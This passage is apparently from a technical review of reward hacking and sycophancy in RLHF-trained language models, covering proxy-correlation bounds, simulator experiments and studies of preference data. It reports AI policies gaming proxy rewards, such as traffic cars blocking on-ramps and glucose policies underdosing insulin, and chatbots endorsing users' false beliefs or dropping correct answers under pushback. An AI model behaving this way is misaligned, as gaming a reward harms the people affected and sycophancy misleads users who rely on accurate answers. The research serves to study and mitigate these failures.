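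If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the result reverses, and average quality grows without limit as β increases, provided that quality has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and errors can average zero at every level of quality without satisfying it. In a counterexample from the paper, quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model is noisy on outputs of middling quality but exact on all others. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs that the model overrates, so selecting ever higher scores returns average quality to its starting level. The errors in Gans's example are worse, since the proxy overrates the poor C and underrates A and B.

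Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, which has light tails, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model overrated. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would require moving over 13 nats from normal behaviour and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

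These reward models therefore showed little sign of the errors that the theorem assumes, which are extreme and can be exploited with little drift from normal behaviour. The test covered two fairly small models and a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Experiments have nonetheless found that quality falls as training against a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on quality.

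### Proxies that work under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason designers pick a proxy in the first place, which is that it tracks the goal on behaviour they know. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. Subtract from each its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there, which gives the standardised rewards $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

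$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\tilde Z\, Z] = r > 0$$

Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This requirement on the proxy is much more lenient than unhackability, because the proxy can be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. In Gans's example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, and hacking begins at about β = 121.

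To turn this into a guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu$ gives the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the reward of each state and action weighted by this share. They measure the distance between the trained and base policies with the chi-squared divergence

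$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{base}})^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}$$

and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average under the trained policy. The left side, which nobody can observe, is the standardised gain in true reward over the base policy. The right side is the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for distance.

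The proof looks at the part of the proxy that true reward doesn't account for, $G = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the base policy, $G$ averages zero, and its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r \cdot r = 1 - r^2$. Because that average is zero, the average of $G$ under the new policy depends only on what has changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum (\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{base}})\,G = \sum \left(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}\;G\right)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}}\right)$$

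The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the squares of the left-hand brackets sum to the variance $1-r^2$, and those of the right-hand brackets sum to $\chi^2$. So

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\le\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Solving for $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]$ gives the theorem.

In Gans's example, a policy that always gives C has a $\chi^2$ of 49 and raises the proxy by 1.25 standard deviations. If C is poor, the distance term is 3.35, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.37 in quality, and the actual loss is 0.34. If C is brilliant, the correlation under the base policy is 0.999, the distance term is 0.36, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.14. The actual gain is 0.245.

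The bound differs between the two versions of C even though the distance is the same, because the correlation $r$ depends on C's true quality. But $r$ has to be estimated from examples. A sample of 50 answers from the base policy has a 36% chance of containing no C, and with only A and B in the sample, the estimated correlation is 1 in both versions. If C appeared once in a million answers, almost any sample of practical size would miss it.

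A negative bound doesn't mean that the policy is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also requires that the new policy take no action that the base policy never takes, so it can't support a change if the only way to improve is a completely new action.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The standard penalty in RLHF compares action distributions, meaning the probabilities of each possible action in a given situation. An occupancy measure also reflects which situations the policy ends up in. The difference matters when the effects of actions accumulate. In a blood glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has a similar action distribution, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy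 range.

They prove that this can defeat almost any penalty on action distributions. A simplified version of the proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and at each step may slip into a bad state it can't leave. The proxy rewards the bad state. Suppose the base policy slips on 1% of steps and the trained policy on 2%, and rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step into the future. In the good state, the two action distributions are only 0.004 nats apart, yet the weighted share of time spent there falls from one half to about one third. If the slip rates and the rate at which rewards lose weight are all ten times smaller, the penalty is also about ten times smaller, but the shares are almost unchanged. So no fixed weight on the penalty is safe in every environment.

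Large changes in action can also be harmless. If a self-driving car's base policy nearly always passes a traffic island on the right, and its new policy always passes on the left, its action distribution at that point changes almost completely. The rest of the journey is the same, so its occupancy measure changes very little.

For a chatbot that writes one reply to each prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are the same, because the prompts come from a dataset whatever the policy does and only the probabilities of the replies can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL divergence this remains true when each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two measures can differ when an agent uses tools or talks with a person, because its actions then affect which situations it faces next.

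Switching to occupancy measures therefore doesn't fix the mismatch between distance and importance in ordinary text. Suppose a base policy writes "color" 99% of the time and "colour" 1% of the time. Always writing "colour" moves the policy 4.6 nats from the base, farther than always giving Gans's poor answer does. Suppose also that a chatbot wrongly says two medicines are safe together 1% of the time, and training raises this to 10%. That moves it 0.14 nats. A penalty on distance discourages the change of spelling far more strongly than the increase in dangerous advice.

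### Tests on traffic, a pandemic, insulin and language

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in simulators where they knew the true reward:

- In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited.
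- In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the goal is the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In the language task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger, more robust one stood in for true reward.

In all of them, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty made the true reward much worse. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

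| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The glucose result supports the theory most clearly. The penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while the penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In traffic, where on-ramps were the problem, even the ordinary KL penalty worked well.

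The language result is weaker. Occupancy and action penalties are the same there, so the comparison is only between chi-squared and KL. Chi-squared divergence penalises rare outputs much more heavily. If an answer has a base probability of one in a million, always producing it gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. But the difference in median reward was 0.13, and results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. The stand-in for true reward was also just another reward model, which the researchers didn't train on directly because they found it could be hacked too.

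They also chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer outside a simulator couldn't do. The theory suggests a weight for the chi-squared penalty, but computing it requires the correlation $r$. But chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to perform well over a wider range of weights, which makes a bad choice less likely.

### Limiting the damage, and the price

A defender of the KL penalty can reply that it only has to keep mistakes small while training makes the improvements available close to the base policy, and that it was never meant to recognise good behaviour. Gans's example partly supports this. Stopping at β = 30 gives a quality of 0.86 if C is poor and 0.90 if C is brilliant, while going all the way to C gives 0.40 if it is poor and 1.00 if it is brilliant. Going all the way therefore risks losing 0.46 to gain 0.10, which makes sense only if the developer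 is more than about 83% confident that C is brilliant.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for restraint. They study an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever leads to the outcomes its proxy scores highest. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold no higher than what a policy can achieve with no knowledge of the world or the goal. Doing serious harm takes skill. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for instance, would probably just fall over.

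Under their conditions, a proxy that is safe for such an agent must contain an enormous amount of information about the true goal. Identifying one safe outcome isn't enough, because it may be unattainable, so the proxy needs to cover a huge number of alternatives. For a coding agent that maintains software over a long period, they suggest this could mean millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe.

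The main version of this result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is implausible for reward models, which are meant to generalise from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between clusters, and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. Real reward models probably generalise better than either version assumes, but less well than a model that understands the goal, so the estimate is better read as a warning than as a measurement.

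The same paper shows that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than the uninformed policy, provided that the uninformed policies differ in how well they actually work. The result proves that a useful setting exists, but doesn't show how to find it without knowing the true reward.

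Penalising departures from normal behaviour also discourages beneficial new behaviour, and how much is lost depends on how good the base policy already is. In the glucose simulator, a policy could stay fairly close to normal behaviour and still achieve most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that answers routine questions, most good answers are already common, so little is lost under a strict penalty. Marklund and colleagues give curing cancer as an example of a goal that a designer could reward without knowing how to reach it. A policy that stayed close to what people already do would be unlikely to find a cure.

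### What would tell good novelty from bad

The penalty includes no evidence about how good the unfamiliar behaviour really is. In Gans's example, one accurate assessment of C would be enough. A developer is much more likely to find C by sampling from the partly trained policy. At β = 100, ten of its answers include at least one C 93% of the time, compared with 18% for ten answers from the base policy. Checking samples during training can therefore reveal a problem that was practically invisible in the original data.

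The assessment also must not share the proxy's error. If raters like C because of its spurious feature, asking more raters will confirm the mistake, just as more video from the same camera would have done for the robot hand. A developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code, the text of the cited source or what happened to the person who took the advice.

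An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty could help decide which outputs to check. It might show that the model was trained on few answers like C, but it would usually be just as high for a brilliant C as for a poor one, so penalising uncertainty without checking the outputs would suppress both.

Marklund and colleagues propose updating the proxy while the agent works. People could respond to what the agent does, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of before pursuing them. Designers would then not need to foresee every kind of behaviour, but the researchers leave open the question of when such updating would prevent catastrophe. It would work best where consequences appear quickly and people can reverse them. A test suite can expose a bad code change within minutes, but the effects of a new way of advising patients may take months to appear, after many people may have followed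 the advice.

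## Theory of sycophancy: how optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Training can drift towards any behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it drifts towards agreeing with users who are wrong. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can. They define a policy's sycophancy as the probability that it endorses the false belief, averaged over such prompts.

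### How optimisation changes the mix of answers

A short derivation shows why the exact solution to the training objective reweights each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$. Let $Z$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers, and define

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)$ in terms of the two policies. Substituting that into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

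$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The $\ln Z$ term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$.

Now let $g(y)$ measure some behaviour, such as agreement or length. Its average under $\pi_\beta$ is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the base policy's average of $g$ leaves

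$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\; e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Because $Z$ is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur with high exponentiated reward among the base policy's answers.

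Agreement is a yes-or-no behaviour, which makes the result simpler. Suppose the base policy agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its corrective ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every corrective one by the same amount, the multiplier is $e$ raised to the power of β times that amount.

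| β × reward lead of agreement | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

The same push adds 20 percentage points to one policy and less than two to the other. The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for the first policy and about 0.01 for the second. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. But a push of 5 still takes the policy that starts at 1% to 60%.

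The 1% is also the rate of agreement after the policy has read the user's claim, and a model's confidence in a fact can fall when someone disputes it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how confident 13 open models were in their answers to multiple-choice questions before any user had commented. When a user then objected and named a different answer, most of the models that had also been trained as chatbots switched from high-confidence answers about as often as from low-confidence ones. High confidence before the user comments is therefore not enough to put a model in the right-hand column of the table.

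### Weak pushes, strong pushes and best-of-N

When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\times\,(\text{average reward of agreeing answers} - \text{average reward of corrective answers})$$

The direction then depends only on which group has the higher average. With a lead of 1 and β = 0.1, the approximation and the exact calculation both raise the 20% policy to 21.6%.

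A stronger push gives more influence to the highest scores in each group, and the group with the lower average can have the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small example, which also works with the groups swapped. Suppose corrective answers all score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, perhaps the warmest and most fluent, score 3. Agreement starts at 20% and falls to 10% at β = 1, so a developer who tested this reward model with a light push would see sycophancy halve. Agreement then rises to 15% at β = 2, 51% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 4.

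Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, it must be one of the N draws and the other N − 1 must not beat it, so its probability is $N\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,U(y)^{N-1}$. The average of a behaviour $g$ therefore changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\; U^{N-1})$$

Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. If every agreeing answer scores above every corrective one, the policy that agrees 20% of the time will agree 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen, whether the gap in scores is 0.01 or 10. In training, a gap of 0.01 would barely matter unless β were very large. The formula also describes best-of-N exactly, whereas training algorithms such as PPO only approximate $\pi_\beta$.

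### How raters' choices create the lead

Optimisation amplifies any lead the reward gives one answer over another, but that lead has to come from the raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters pick an agreeing answer $y_1$ over a corrective answer $y_0$ with probability $P$, the fitted scores differ by the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Even a 60% preference for agreement creates a lead of 0.41, which at β = 5 is enough to raise the probability of agreement from 20% to 65%.

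Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, meaning pairs with one agreeing and one corrective answer:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there are enough comparisons, $B$ equals the difference between the two groups' average rewards. A positive $B$ therefore means weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. The bias favours whatever the user believes, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't remove it.

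$B$ can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and beat corrective answers 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse the false belief so recklessly that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons with corrective answers overall. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the reckless ones, so $B$ is −0.09 and agreement gets a lower average reward. The paper proves that this can happen even when agreement wins almost every comparison. If the agreeing and corrective answers swap roles in this example, raters mostly prefer corrections but the average reward favours agreement.

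A negative $B$ does little to prevent agreement from growing under stronger optimisation. In this example, agreement begins to grow once β passes about 0.1, because by then training has made the reckless answers rare, and the mild ones still score higher than the corrections. At β = 1, the policy that started at 20% has reached 25%.

The link between $B$ and the reward also weakens when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. In the paper's counterexample, raters usually prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, which a single score per answer can't reproduce. Although $B$ is +0.32, the best-fitting reward model scores agreement lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough $B$ still guarantees that agreement scores higher on average. If all true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, an average prediction error of two percentage points can cancel a $B$ of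 at most 0.22.

Raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the misconception and pick the answer that matches their own view. If the second cause matters much, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, since they hold the belief the prompt expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters, but they didn't test this. Testing it would require giving the same prompts and answers to the prompt writers and to other raters, and comparing $B$.

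### Measuring the lead in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public set of prompts for measuring sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they are really not sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half under a hidden instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user had challenged an earlier answer.

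These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the 30–40% may also partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user tends to produce encouraging, confident prose, and they didn't control for length or tone. Not every prompt contains a clear error, either. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

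The second test checked whether the measured reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction did. This is partly true by construction, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning answers. But it shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO than in the version it started from, but a single pair of models can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

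### The smallest correction

A biased reward model still contains useful information about clarity, relevance and tone, which a developer would lose by discarding it. Shapira and colleagues instead consider only policies that agree with false claims no more often than the base policy does, and look for the one closest to the fully trained policy in KL divergence. They prove that exactly one such policy exists, and that training produces it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of each agreeing answer on prompts with a false claim.

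The size of λ follows from the two-group formula. Subtracting λ multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ and leaves $m_0$ alone. Agreement stays at its starting level when the two are equal, so

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

and λ is zero if $m_1$ is already the smaller. When every agreeing answer has the same lead, λ is simply that lead. In the example with rare high scores, no correction is needed at β = 1 or β = 2, but λ is 0.47 at β = 3 and 0.85 at β = 4. A penalty that suits one training run can thus be too small for a longer one. Within each group, the penalty leaves the answers' relative probabilities as they were, so the clearest corrections still gain on the muddled ones.

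Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This penalty holds average agreement at the base level, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't reduce what was already there. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, so holding such models at their starting level would leave nearly all of it in place.

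### Penalties in practice

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this form. Their detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activity and trained on about 400 labelled answers. When trained only on examples about opinions, the probe learned to mark down all agreement, so they added questions with right answers and treated agreement with a correct user as acceptable.

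They then subtracted a weighted probe score from the reward and used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 draws. The model commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and they measured how far the comments followed the user's taste. With UltraRM, a reward model fitted partly to human preferences, more draws made the comments follow the user more closely, and the penalty reversed this. With Starling-RM, fitted only to AI-generated preferences, more draws reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. The theory allows for both results, because the direction depends on the reward model. However, they didn't train a policy against the probe or measure the penalty's effect on other qualities.

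Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did train policies with an agreement penalty, as one of five reward terms. The others rewarded behaviour such as following the evidence in the prompt and holding a position under pressure. A model could score moderately well on those four terms by giving noncommittal, agreeable answers, so the penalty covered hedging as well as endorsement of the user's opinion. When the researchers removed the penalty, their combined measure of hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures barely changed.

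On a test where the user suggests a wrong answer, the full method lowered the rate of sycophancy by about 16 percentage points in each of five models. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55%. The method did not help on prompts where the model needed to challenge the user's framing of a situation or a moral judgement.

Any such penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a claim by choosing which facts to mention, and a detector may score that as neutral. Optimisation will then favour the endorsements that the detector misses, just as it favours any other error in the reward. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, similarly found that a lie detector could flag truthful answers too often to be practical when the training data differed from the data used to build it. The penalty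 proposed by Shapira and colleagues also applies only where the user is wrong, so somebody has to know which claims are false. Developers can know this for factual questions with established answers, but it is much harder to judge a user's account of a quarrel with a friend.

### Idealisations and other routes to sycophancy

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as closely as possible, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Its analysis of raters and the penalty also treats each response as either agreeing or not. Real reward models generalise from limited data, and policies have limited capacity, so errors of the kind discussed under drift can add to the predicted effect or reverse it. Shapira and colleagues derived their minimal correction but did not test it, and they leave open whether it preserves more of the benefits of preference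 training than a cruder penalty.

Xu and colleagues instead explain sycophancy by a limit in the agent's model of human preferences. The model has only one dimension, on which the agent can't represent honesty and agreement separately. If the feedback rewards agreement, the agent comes to believe that people want agreement. Both accounts start from feedback that favours agreement, but Shapira and colleagues don't have to assume anything about what the system believes, because in their account the reweighting alone produces the change.

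Preference training may increase sycophancy even when the feedback doesn't favour agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with DPO. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model dropped it 32% of the time after DPO, up from 12% before. Yet the preferred and rejected answers in the training data agreed with users about equally often. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so those pairs favoured correction.

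The likely source is the pair of models that wrote many of the answers. A large model wrote the preferred ones and a small model wrote the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. DPO rewards whatever makes text more typical of the large model than of the small one, and this effect seems to have extended to behaviour that the training pairs never showed. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

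The size of the increase depends on the test. Yang and colleagues used more elaborate objections on the same OLMo model and found a rise of only about three points, from a much higher starting point. The covariance theorem can still hold in such a case, since the reward implicit in DPO may well favour giving way. But a developer who checked the training pairs would have found no preference for agreement.

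## Measurements of preference data and reward models

The direct evidence that raters reward agreement dates from 2023, when researchers mostly from Anthropic released *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers then examined what such feedback rewards.

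### A regression on 15,000 comparisons

They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

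Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that best explains the crowdworkers' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score built from 23 named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, as no single feature shifted a 50-50 choice beyond about 56 to 44. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being preferred. The belief feature didn't record whether the user was right, so confirming a correct belief also counted as a match.

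### Polished agreement against correction

For a more precise test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to each. The first corrected the user without explanation ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), the second corrected the user and explained why, and the third agreed with the user. The third reply was the one that a reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 drafts.

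The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. But a bare correction is a poor answer, so this may reflect a preference for substance as much as for agreement. The agreeing reply usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, so on the hardest ones the reward model may just have made the same error as the user.

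Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and weren't the people who supposedly held the belief. Their choices therefore measure how easily a persuasive falsehood fools a third party, not how much users want to hear that they are right.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' misattributions more often and more often slanted its feedback towards the user's taste. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed.

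The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first. So selecting answers with the reward model often reduced sycophancy, but by much less than it could have.

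### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

A measure of sycophancy that counts agreement with users who are right will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) uses an automated grader to separate such agreement from sycophancy. A language model first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates how agreeable the answer is on a seven-point scale, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). If the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the grader flags it as inappropriate agreement.

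Hedging can count as agreement. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the answer calls the science "complex and still debated". The grader should flag this, because the answer treats a settled question as open.

The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples and expert labels on 93% of another 99. On the real datasets, however, three language models used as graders agreed only moderately with one another. The default grader flagged 42% of answers and the most lenient one flagged 31%, but the main result had the same direction with all three.

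Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three collections of human choices:

- In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves.
- In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compared answers to their own prompts, usually from two different models.
- In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries picked one of four answers, in a project designed to capture diverse values.

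The margin below is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

In all three, ties were the most common result. When the results are split by type of claim, the margin also isn't largest where the user was wrong. It should be if raters simply liked flattery, because the flattering and honest answers differ most there.

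| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, agreeing with the user raised raters' preference for a response most when the user was right or the question was open, and little when the user's moral claim was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, agreeing with such claims had an effect of +23.4%, the best evidence in the study that some raters reward bad moral support. In one of the study's moral examples, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from several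 accounts.

Some of these groups may be small, because the study reports every group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance could shift a margin by about 14 points either way. A shift of that size would not explain the Arena figure, but it might explain the small negative one for Community Alignment.

Raters also disliked answers that wrongly contradicted a user, whether that user was the rater or someone else. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points less likely than the rejected one to challenge a valid claim. The preference for agreeable answers is therefore partly a preference for accuracy.

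### How the annotation protocol matters

An Arena voter often has a stake in the question, whereas a paid annotator judging for a project on diverse values may see the job differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles help explain the differences between the datasets. For example, as the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the margin in favor of agreeable answers rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

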